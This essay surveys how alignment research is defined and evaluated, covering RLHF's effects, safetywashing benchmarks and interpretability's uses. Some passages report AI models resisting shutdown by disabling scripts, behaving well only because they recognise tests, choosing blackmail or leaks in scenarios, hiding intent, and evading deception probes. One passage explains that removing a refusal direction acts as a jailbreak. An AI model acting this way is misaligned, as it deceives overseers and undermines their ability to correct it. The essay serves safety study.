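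Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five papers, including the one by Madry's team. They judge that its method clearly improves the balance between safety and capabilities, because it makes models harder to fool while reducing their accuracy on normal images and making training much more expensive. But the same drawbacks count against it on the question about competition, and they acknowledge that the method isn't used in most practical applications of image classification. A method that makes AI less useful has a low *C*, but it may also have a low *S*, because companies won't adopt it unless someone makes it cheaper or the law requires it.

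Another sheet is for one of their own papers, which introduced 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. They disclose that they contributed to capabilities research by modifying a popular software library to run GPT-2 more efficiently, but they left the box for advancing general capabilities unticked, reasoning that other tools already offered similar gains. This is a reasonable judgement about a small effect, but researchers grading their own work will often have to decide whether a side effect is too small to matter, and they have an interest in deciding that it is.

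Hendrycks and Mazeika rate twelve areas from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). The ratings are meant for choosing problems rather than judging papers. Nine of the twelve areas get the top mark for importance, so the ranking depends mostly on the other two ratings. Research on honest AI gets three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Transparency, their name for interpretability, gets one for both. Less than two years earlier, Critch had given interpretability six out of ten for neglect. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe their ratings as rough estimates that will probably change.

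They agree with Critch about some research on human preferences, but for a different reason. Users prefer smarter models, so training a language model on what users like can amount to making it generally more capable. They would rather researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They likewise divide truthfulness into accuracy, honesty and calibration (having the right degree of confidence), and recommend working on the last two because greater accuracy is plainly an advance in capabilities.

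Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's approach, good intentions don't make up for advancing capabilities when researchers build a frontier model to study its alignment. Some people say that safety research needs more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of neglected safety problems to work on, and that safety researchers can let others advance capabilities and then study the results.

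### Whether the work would happen anyway

On the Effective Altruism Forum, TW123 proposes identifying what they tentatively call "pro-social" research on existential risk from AI, instead of asking whether research is "real alignment". Such research must have some chance of reducing that risk, after allowing for possible harm such as speeding up AI development. It must also be research that the market, the government, public opinion and the pursuit of status in Silicon Valley don't encourage enough.

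The second condition improves on a simple estimate of benefits. If a company is about to run the same experiment for commercial reasons, a safety researcher who runs it first may bring the result forward by only a few weeks. The *S* and *C* in the formula should measure the difference the researcher makes, not the full value of the result. Researchers can use the same reasoning to excuse some capabilities externalities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did for their faster software.

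TW123 thought the proposal resembled effective altruism's usual advice to look for large, tractable and neglected problems. But that advice can discourage people from joining a worthwhile project because other altruists are already working on it. TW123 would discount only the work that outside incentives produce, so the project would still qualify if it needed more people than those incentives attracted.

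TW123 wanted to know whom to praise and where to advise people to work, so it made sense to ask what would happen without those people. That test is less suitable for classifying papers. A method for detecting deception could qualify this year but not next year because customers had started to pay for it, even if it was no less useful for safety.

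## Whether a contribution can be judged in advance

The formula *S* − *C* helps people choose projects only if someone can estimate both terms before the work starts. Two of Ngo's objections in *Defining alignment research* concern these estimates. One is that important research often affects fields its authors weren't thinking about. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and arrived at laws that govern every object on earth. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and found principles that apply to all life. These connections usually became apparent only as the work went on. Ngo expects a big breakthrough in understanding neural networks to be useful in many ways too, for capabilities as well as safety.

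His examples are rare successes. Most papers make modest contributions, and a specialist can often guess who will use them. But if a few breakthroughs account for most of a field's progress, forecasts that work only for modest papers will miss most of that progress.

### Research that serves both ends

Ngo lists several kinds of alignment research that have advanced capabilities or plausibly will, including interpretability. RLHF makes language models more obedient, but it also makes them better at carrying out a task coherently from beginning to end.

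Scalable oversight can improve training data as well as catch misbehavior. Ngo cites a paper in which models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Correcting these errors would make the next model more accurate, whether or not anyone was worried about misbehavior.

Eliciting latent knowledge is research on extracting knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. People could use it to find out whether a model has information showing that its own plan is dangerous. But AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, probably contains knowledge about protein folding that nobody has extracted, and the same techniques might let other AI systems use that knowledge.

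A mathematical account of how agents pursue goals could help people design a more effective agent as well as predict what a dangerous one would do, even though agent foundations seems to be the research furthest from any product. MIRI kept its work secret because it worried about helping people build such agents. The reviewer who proposed new axes for Ngo's grid once had a rule that the parts that make a machine dangerous should be added last, so researchers would start with theory that doesn't immediately let anyone build agents. The reviewer now thinks there may be too little time to work in that order.

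These examples suggest that *C* is rarely zero, but not that it is unpredictable. A funder could foresee both uses of an error-finding model without knowing which would matter more.

### Disagreement about which effects are good

Ngo's other objection is that researchers disagree about how AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and therefore about which effects of research are good. This would be a problem even if they could foresee every effect. The harder they think alignment is, the more likely they are to consider most existing research useless or harmful, as Yudkowsky does. Christiano has defended work on RLHF and on language-model agents, and alignment researchers closer to mainstream machine learning approve of even more of the existing research.

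In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that an intervention can advance alignment in one sense and set it back in another. They distinguish three ideals. Task Reliability means that an AI does what people want it to do, so any lack of competence counts as misalignment. Social Judiciousness means that its outputs don't create or worsen undesirable trends in the society that uses it. Takeover Avoidance means that it doesn't optimize for undesirable effects in the real world. This last ideal is motivated by the fear that a system smarter than people will hide its objective until nobody can interfere.

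Suppose researchers find a way to make chatbots invent fewer facts. This improves Task Reliability, and it helps Social Judiciousness because fewer false claims will circulate. But it also makes the models more competent. Someone worried about takeover may fear that a model with a better grasp of its situation will be better at scheming against its overseers or at "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). The same work could count as a contribution under two ideals and a setback under the third.

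The example shows a possible downside but not its size. Jha and colleagues leave open how often work to stop models inventing facts measurably increases the abilities a scheming model would need. People who fear takeover also have a reason to want accurate models, because they may need them to check other models. Some work involves little conflict between goals. Jha and colleagues accept, for example, that filtering the training data could serve both Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance with little loss of Task Reliability.

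They also claim that no single ideal can unify the three if an intervention can promote one and damage another, but this doesn't follow. A drug can help the heart and harm the liver, yet doctors still have a single concept of health. They do need some idea of how much harm to the liver is acceptable. A single measure of contribution to alignment would likewise have to weigh the three ideals against each other, and the weights would depend heavily on how likely a takeover is. As Jha and colleagues point out, disagreement here is largely about facts, because almost nobody wants a takeover. Evidence could narrow it, but funders have to decide in the meantime.

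### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is a good test of both objections because people have had several years to observe its effects and have argued about them in detail. OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF in a narrower sense, rewarding outputs that a second model predicted people would rate highly. ChatGPT came out a few days after text-davinci-003. Two months later it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate that a participant in the dispute quoted.

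*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends Christiano's work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Before then, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might eventually fail. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could study its failures and build something better. One candidate was debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate needs much of the same machinery as RLHF. He also thought that safety researchers who avoided everything commercially useful would be bad at implementing their own proposals.

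Christiano thought the downsides of RLHF work were small. He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable enough. He thought holding it back would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made progress more abrupt when they found out. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he put less value on earlier delays. In a footnote added much later, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

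One commenter found this baffling so soon after the release of ChatGPT. The commenter thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. In the commenter's view, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and so had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. No other company focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

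Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He said training on examples of good dialogue would have had a similar effect. He added that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if Christiano had warned him.

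Their disagreement shrank when they compared numbers. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He guessed that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic's figure was closer to eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does. These are all estimates of *C*. Neither said how many weeks RLHF had saved for safety, so even if they had agreed on *C*, they couldn't have calculated whether the work was worth it.

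Another commenter under Christiano's post argued that his work on RLHF couldn't have done more good than harm, because it made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. The reply was that doing something sooner matters, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. That is right, but if developing RLHF early gave safety researchers more time, it may have given companies more time as well. Christiano's case therefore requires the early years to have helped safety more than business. He argued that they did, because he did the work before RLHF had much commercial importance.

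Some critics also thought that RLHF made the models themselves more dangerous. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more goal-directed, and retells Christiano's story about a model that OpenAI rewarded for positive sentiment. The model learned to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about them whatever the prompt. Christiano thought that RLHF was probably no less safe than other ways of making an equally useful model, but he was uncertain.

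The behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, doesn't settle whether RLHF makes the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. The chatbot was aggressive towards users in early 2023, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. One critic took this as evidence that RLHF does make the difference. Another participant in the debate replied that Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI may have changed the training data as well as the method.

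By 2026, some of these claims were easier to assess. Researchers such as Irving had taken RLHF from OpenAI to DeepMind and Anthropic when they changed jobs, so its spread is weak evidence that everyone would have invented it anyway. Christiano had already conceded that debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they started working. He found this the most convincing argument that his early work had little impact, since people could have waited and done something else in the meantime.

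Christiano was right that researchers can learn a lot from systems that work. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested models in fictional scenarios where they could choose to blackmail someone or leak information. One model did so in 85% of its decisions and another in 1%. Nobody could have learned this from the language models of 2018. But if such models arrived only a few weeks earlier because of RLHF, so did the experiments.

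Research from 2025 cited by Jha and colleagues also gives some support to the critics' complaint that RLHF covers up problems, suggesting that training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning can lead it to hide its intent. Christiano answers that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, but this doesn't help the users of a model that has learned to hide its intent. Even now, the sign of *S* − *C* for RLHF depends on what would have happened without the early work, which nobody can observe.

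### Measuring capability instead of forecasting it

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to replace arguments about which research helps safety with measurements. They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on twelve tests of general capability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most:

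**capability score of a model = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂**

Each *z* is the model's standardized score on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chatbots' results. Ren and colleagues then checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behavior.

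| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Knowing everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Avoiding social bias (three main tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | 0.78 to 0.89 |
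| Withstanding altered or misleading text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Withstanding jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 to −0.81 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

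The choice of measure could matter as much as the topic. Among common measures of calibration, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while one that measures only the calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

Ren and colleagues recommend that people who create safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability and try to design benchmarks where that correlation is low. They want developers to claim progress on safety only if safety has improved more than it would have from greater capability alone. They also conclude that theoretical arguments about alignment are a poor guide to research, and that it is hard to predict which benchmarks will be independent of capability.

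The measurements are useful, but they support less than this. Ren and colleagues set out arguments for and against each research area but didn't ask anyone to predict the correlations, so they didn't measure how well people can predict them. They also compared different models, which doesn't show what a new safety method would do to any one model. For example, the scalable oversight benchmarks are sets of hard questions, and more capable models naturally answer more of them correctly. An oversight experiment uses such questions to test whether a person or a weaker model can judge a stronger model's answers. Ren and colleagues reply that in practice the methods tend to improve question-answering, and that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on a model's reasoning steps that makes it better at mathematics. If so, some of the work that Christiano hoped RLHF would lead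 to has become capabilities research.

Later studies confirm part of the result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found most of their bias tests fairly independent of capability. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model can fail BBQ, a popular bias test, simply by reasoning badly.

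They also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format were often more alike than benchmarks of the same concept, so a correlation with capability may partly reflect how the benchmark is scored. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found three main factors: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. A developer could improve one of these without improving the others.

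The correlations can also change with the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues asked models to judge whether records of AI agents' actions showed unsafe behavior. Among the first nine models tested, the ability to recognize safe records had a correlation of 0.85 with a standard test of knowledge. Among twenty models the correlation was only 0.16, though a measure that also gave credit for spotting unsafe records still had a correlation of 0.71. A funder who relied on the first nine models would have wrongly concluded that the ability to recognize safe records is closely tied to general knowledge.

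### Acting on uncertain forecasts

The main reply to Ngo is that funders have to choose between projects anyway. A funder with more applications than money will favor some projects even without written forecasts, perhaps because the applicants or their ideas are familiar. Writing the forecasts down at least lets other people find any mistakes in them.

Even weak forecasts can be useful for making grants. Suppose that half of all projects lengthen the lead time for safety by a month and the other half shorten it by a month. Funding projects at random gains nothing on average. A funder who classifies 60% of projects correctly, and funds only those judged helpful, gains a fifth of a month per grant on average. But that funder would also misclassify 40% of projects, so forecasts good enough for making grants could still be a poor way to define a field.

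This reply depends on the forecasts being better than chance. They might not be if everyone a funder consults has the same mistaken view of how AI will cause harm, and consulting more people who share that view wouldn't help.

Funders could test whether contributions can be judged in advance by recording forecasts for the projects they reject as well as those they support, and having other people score them five or ten years later. The forecasts would need to be checkable, such as whether a company uses the method to test its models for deception, or whether developers use it to train more capable ones. Critch's ratings from 2020 and those of Hendrycks and Mazeika from 2022 are old enough to revisit, but a score out of ten for helpfulness doesn't predict any specific event that could be checked now. Memory is a poor substitute for written forecasts. The critic of RLHF recalled Christiano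 saying years earlier that the method was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, but admitted that this recollection might be wrong.

Some existing practices come close to testing whether a contribution can be judged in advance. Every year, the LessWrong Review selects the posts on that forum that have held up best, and a notice under Christiano's post suggests using prediction markets to forecast the results. This would test whether people can predict what the community will still value, rather than what will make AI safer. Before adding more models to one of their analyses, Wang, Han and colleagues wrote down a prediction that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks would be between −0.20 and 0.25. It was −0.16. But they were forecasting a result they would soon have, and it is harder to forecast what other people will do with a result.

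Scored forecasts also wouldn't show what would have happened without a project. A funder could learn something about this by choosing at random among borderline applications and checking how many rejected projects went ahead anyway.

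## Interpretability under each definition

Interpretability researchers have had a similar but smaller dispute to the one about alignment research, over the word "mechanistic". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds causal mechanisms in a neural network that explain at least part of how it turns an input into an output. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

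Work on induction heads is mechanistic in both technical senses. When a language model is given "ABABA" and predicts "B", some of its attention heads search for an earlier "A" while others attend to the letter that followed it. By contrast, a probe might show that a model's activations encode whether a noun is plural. This describes the model's internals but doesn't show that the model uses the information, so of the two technical senses, it fits only the broad one. If the person who trained the probe is a linguist with no ties to the mechanistic interpretability community, the work isn't mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense either.

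Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The account of induction heads would fail this test because it leaves out how the model recognizes a repeating pattern. Most of the community's early work would also fail.

The two technical senses are based on subject matter and method, and the narrow cultural sense is based on affiliation. None of the four senses depends on why researchers do the work or whether it makes AI safer.

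### Two communities with much the same methods

Saphra and Wiegreffe blame the confusion on a historical accident. Language-processing researchers had their own interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and the main language-processing conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. Meanwhile, most interpretability research in computer vision produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's answer. Doubts about these maps were growing. Olah's analysis of circuits was new in computer vision, and he called it "mechanistic" to distinguish it from saliency maps.

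Olah's colleagues switched from image models to language models in 2021, as language models became the most exciting systems to study. Newcomers followed, often from outside language processing or even outside machine learning. Many came because they thought AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it better would help. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community opposed publishing at all, fearing it would help make AI more capable. As a result, many language-processing researchers didn't know that a second community was studying the same models.

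The two groups use many of the same methods. Both look for neurons that respond to particular concepts, study what attention heads attend to and train probes. They have also had the same arguments. Early probing studies lacked proper baselines, and many of the methods seemed to find more information in random values than in trained ones. Researchers now raise a related worry about sparse autoencoders, networks meant to break a model's activations into many separately meaningful features. In both cases, finding a feature doesn't show that the model relies on it, so researchers have to change the feature and see what happens.

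By 2022, the boundary was hard to state in technical terms. Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, wrote in a guide that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching, the swapping technique the Redwood team used, as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited for it as non-mechanistic. Mechanistic researchers have since returned to gradient-based saliency methods, the kind of work the name was supposed to exclude.

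Saphra and Wiegreffe assigned papers to one community or the other based on the authors' networks and background. They counted a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors had entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability or alignment community, and placed it in the other group if its lead authors had close ties to language-processing conferences. This is a reasonable way to write a history of two groups of people, but it has gaps as a way to classify papers. Somebody could meet both conditions by entering through an alignment training program and later forming close ties to those conferences, while a computer-vision researcher might meet neither.

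Saphra and Wiegreffe come from language processing, and in part of their history they complain about newcomers who didn't read the earlier work. But they also credit the mechanistic community with most of interpretability's new popularity and with some advances. For example, earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, and the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact.

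If the alignment community lost interest in mechanistic interpretability, many researchers and some of the money might leave, but others would continue the same research out of curiosity or a belief that people should understand their tools. Under a definition by affiliation, their experiments would no longer count as alignment research, even though the experiments themselves had not changed.

### The argument over Chris Olah

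The commenter who found Olah's work nearly irrelevant to alignment was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He judged the work by his own model of the alignment problem, but blamed Olah's motivation for its irrelevance. These are compatible, because he used the motivation to explain the irrelevance, not as evidence for it.

Ngo writes in *Defining alignment research* that he is confident Olah cares about alignment, having talked to him. But he can't tell whether Olah's motivation is 90% concern for alignment and 10% fascination with neural networks, or the other way round, and he doubts that anyone could meaningfully measure it. If a definition by intent counts only research whose goals are *primarily* about alignment, then whether some of the best-known work in the field qualifies would depend on a proportion that may not exist.

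This objection to the definition by intent doesn't depend on the value of Olah's work. Even if Habryka is right that the work hardly helps, it would be odd if someone could read all of it without learning what kind of research it was. A defender of the definition could also agree with Ngo that Olah has done more for alignment than almost anyone, and still call his papers extremely useful basic science.

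The two disputes become one only if alignment research is defined by contribution. Ngo would then have to treat Olah's work as a central example of alignment research, while Habryka would say it barely qualifies. They would disagree even though both know the work, so this definition also fails Ngo's test. Someone could read everything Olah has written and still not know whether it is alignment research, because that depends on how AI is likely to go wrong.

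Others have doubted the work's value on more practical grounds, because its results could come too late to use. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes mechanistic interpretability as probably the most broadly respected direction in the field, with Olah as its most respected researcher. It grants that the approach may well produce fundamental insights, but compares it to doing particle physics to secure a nuclear reactor that is due to start in two hours.

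### Uses in auditing

The evidence on this question has improved since Ngo and Habryka argued about it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes one of the clearest cases, Anthropic's pre-release audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

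Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction in a model's activations that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. They derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to make the model less aware that it was being tested. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Without this work, Anthropic might have trusted the 0% result.

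But the 8% figure depends on the choice of steering vector. Lindsey's team found that a number of vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it blackmail anyone. A vector might also contain something related to misalignment and so cause the behavior it is supposed to reveal. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but it considers the possibility important to check. It also considers current alignment tests highly contrived.

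Another use is finding a model's hidden goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to discover it. Sparse autoencoders helped them find it. Because the organizers knew the goal, they could check whether the investigators had understood the model, which is seldom possible with a real product. But the investigators also had a dataset containing a small share of obviously suspicious training documents. As the DeepMind team points out, some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents, and it is unclear whether they would work on a model that had acquired a hidden goal by accident.

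Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a series of math problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

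These cases show interpretability helping safety in small ways. A definition by contribution would include some of it, and the audit of Sonnet 4.5 is a better example than most. The cases offer less support for the belief that the help comes from a deep understanding of neural networks. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete picture of what was going on inside Sonnet, and the team's simple vector worked at least as well as methods based on sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the same case to argue that researchers should try simple methods first.

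### Uses in making models more capable

Ngo expected interpretability to serve both ends, and *Defining alignment research* gives activation steering as a way to get more capable behavior out of a model. The argument that it already has comes partly from people who want interpretability to succeed. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, listed its practical benefits in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to answer the charge that the field has produced no major innovations. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for tracing a network's outputs to parts of its input, and used it to find an image classifier that was the best of its time. Potts says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and BASED, which are an alternative to the usual design of language models. He also credits interpretability with an improvement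 to image-processing Transformers that came from adding extra tokens called registers.

Potts counts every item on this list in the field's favor, but someone worried about AI progress would see each as a possible harm. Defining alignment research by contribution requires knowing how much sooner these improvements came because of interpretability, which the list doesn't show.

The post *A rocket interpretability analogy* compares interpretability with the American space program, which was funded partly because rockets had military value, and suggests that AI companies favor interpretability because it may make their models more capable. One commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway.

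Other participants suggested three counterexamples, which included Hyena, a design for handling long texts with less computation, and Anthropic's work on steering vectors. The skeptic hadn't looked closely at Hyena but expected most such designs to disappoint. That is a fair reason to doubt Hyena, but it doesn't settle the question. On steering, the skeptic saw no clear sign that using sparse autoencoders worked better than other methods.

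The third suggestion was Olah's influence on how people think about neural networks. The commenter who proposed it compared his work to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a popular textbook that has probably helped many machine-learning researchers, though nobody could point to a particular result it made possible. The skeptic replied that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, and asked for an example. Their disagreement would be difficult to settle even with full access to the companies' research. If Olah's explanations have helped thousands of engineers a little, they have presumably helped safety researchers in the same way, and a list of inventions would show neither effect.

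One project that Nanda's team supervised shows how a gain in performance can be less alarming than it looks. The researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, and noticed that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They then let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to go back and reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. On a benchmark, the result would count as a large improvement to the base model, but the better model already existed, and the experiment mainly showed what its extra training had taught it.

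Interpretability can also weaken a model's safeguards. Researchers found that language models' refusals depend largely on a single direction in their activations. Removing that direction makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The finding helps explain how safety training works, but anyone who can modify the model's internals can use it as a jailbreak. A simple comparison between safety and capabilities misses this harm because the model doesn't become more capable.

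On the evidence so far, interpretability has improved performance somewhat, but nobody has shown that it greatly changed the pace of AI progress. The skeptic in the rocket discussion expected interpretability to become useful for capabilities as it improved, but was unsure whether it would help more than working on capabilities directly. If it does become useful in this way, its record so far could be a poor guide to its effects over the next few years.

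### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's team had another reason for writing about the Sonnet audit. In December 2025 they announced that they had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, noted that their field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. But Nanda had come to think its most ambitious vision was probably dead.

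The change followed a disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for any practical purpose. The researchers learned more when they set themselves tasks, which showed that they had misjudged the usefulness of a method they knew very well. They had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. They also say they would certainly have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as awareness of being tested, which was wrong too.

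The team now starts with a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and then chooses a task on current models that tracks progress towards it. It advises people who prefer to follow their curiosity to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they have found. The team warns that a task can mislead. For example, a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by flagging models that write "I should lie now" but miss every model that deceives without saying so.

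The team doesn't consider this work to still be mechanistic interpretability, and doesn't think that matters. It used to take only projects that examined a model's internals in order to understand the model. It now accepts projects that either work with the internals or aim at understanding, such as steering a model without understanding it, or understanding a model by reading what it writes. In effect, the team now chooses projects by expected contribution rather than subject matter. Some of the new projects are further from the alignment corner of Ngo's grid because they study behavior rather than cognition, even though the team's aims are now more directly about safety.

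Ngo objected to the change in a reply to the post. He thought that asking how research will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important scientific discoveries. He had already argued that the uses of such discoveries are hard to foresee. The team had partly anticipated this objection. They accept that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they expect the field to do too much of it anyway, because most researchers enjoy it.

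Elsewhere in the discussion, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from what Ngo called engineering. Ngo answered that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations were more or less the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. They disagree about what kind of research works, and changing the definition of alignment research wouldn't resolve that.

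Leo Gao defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks researchers have made plenty of progress in finding circuits that are simpler and match the model's real workings more closely. He argues that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to find out what is going on. A commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because AI systems learn more of the real world's detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter thought Gao might instead ask only that a person be able to answer any particular question about the model, given plenty of time.

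*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists that research needs to engage with real behavior and data, but argues that each of the two camps is missing something. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is more critical of the pragmatic approach and calls it "quietly broken". It objects to keeping the tools of interpretability while judging them by whether they improve a chosen measure.

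I find the pragmatists' case stronger for choosing the next project than for deciding what the whole field should do. The failures of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks are good evidence about sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence about methods nobody has invented yet. Nanda's team doesn't claim otherwise. It presents complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and wants more researchers, but not all, to be pragmatic.

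### Interpretability in the training process

In 2026 a different argument began, about whether developers should use interpretability to train models as well as to examine them. Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability, argued that they should. Its *Intentional design* describes training as an extremely expensive lottery ticket, because developers choose the data and the objective without understanding how these choices shape the model, and find out what they have made only afterwards. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to guide training as it happens.

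Many safety researchers are wary of using interpretability tools in training. Suppose a company penalizes a model during training whenever a deception probe gives a positive result. The model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe would give the same result in both cases, so the company could no longer use it to tell them apart. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" because training against any method of interpretation eventually makes that method less reliable.

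Goodfire has said it knows about the risk and is managing it. One participant wondered whether its approach might avoid the problem by splitting each training update into meaningful components and applying only some of them. Another replied that people can't identify and correctly interpret every component, as this would require, so the training pressure would move into the parts they didn't understand. A third thought some ways of connecting interpretability to a model's rewards might be very helpful for safety, and compared them to the innate reactions that give people compassion.

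*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that this is a fairly normal topic for safety researchers, several of whom have already worked on it. Its author isn't sure that companies should ever train their best models this way, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. In a milder example from Nanda's team, two researchers they supervised removed certain concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model wouldn't learn from a misleading pattern in the data. The same method helped prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned as a side effect of fine-tuning.

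One critic replied to the same post that the real objection was to helping frontier companies do this for money. The critic wanted to keep interpretability as a "held-out test set", like exam questions that a teacher doesn't use in class. The author answered that it would be surprising if Goodfire planned to sell such a service. Publishing the research could still help a company that wanted to use the technique, so the distinction between studying it and selling it may not last long. But without the research, people wouldn't know how quickly a probe becomes unreliable, or whether some methods survive training better than others.

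This dispute affects the comparison between *S* and *C* because it suggests that *S* itself could be negative. A company that trains against its best probe may make no progress toward safe AI and lose a tool it was relying on. Most people who argue about dual use assume that a safety method helps safety and may also help capabilities.

### Five pieces of work

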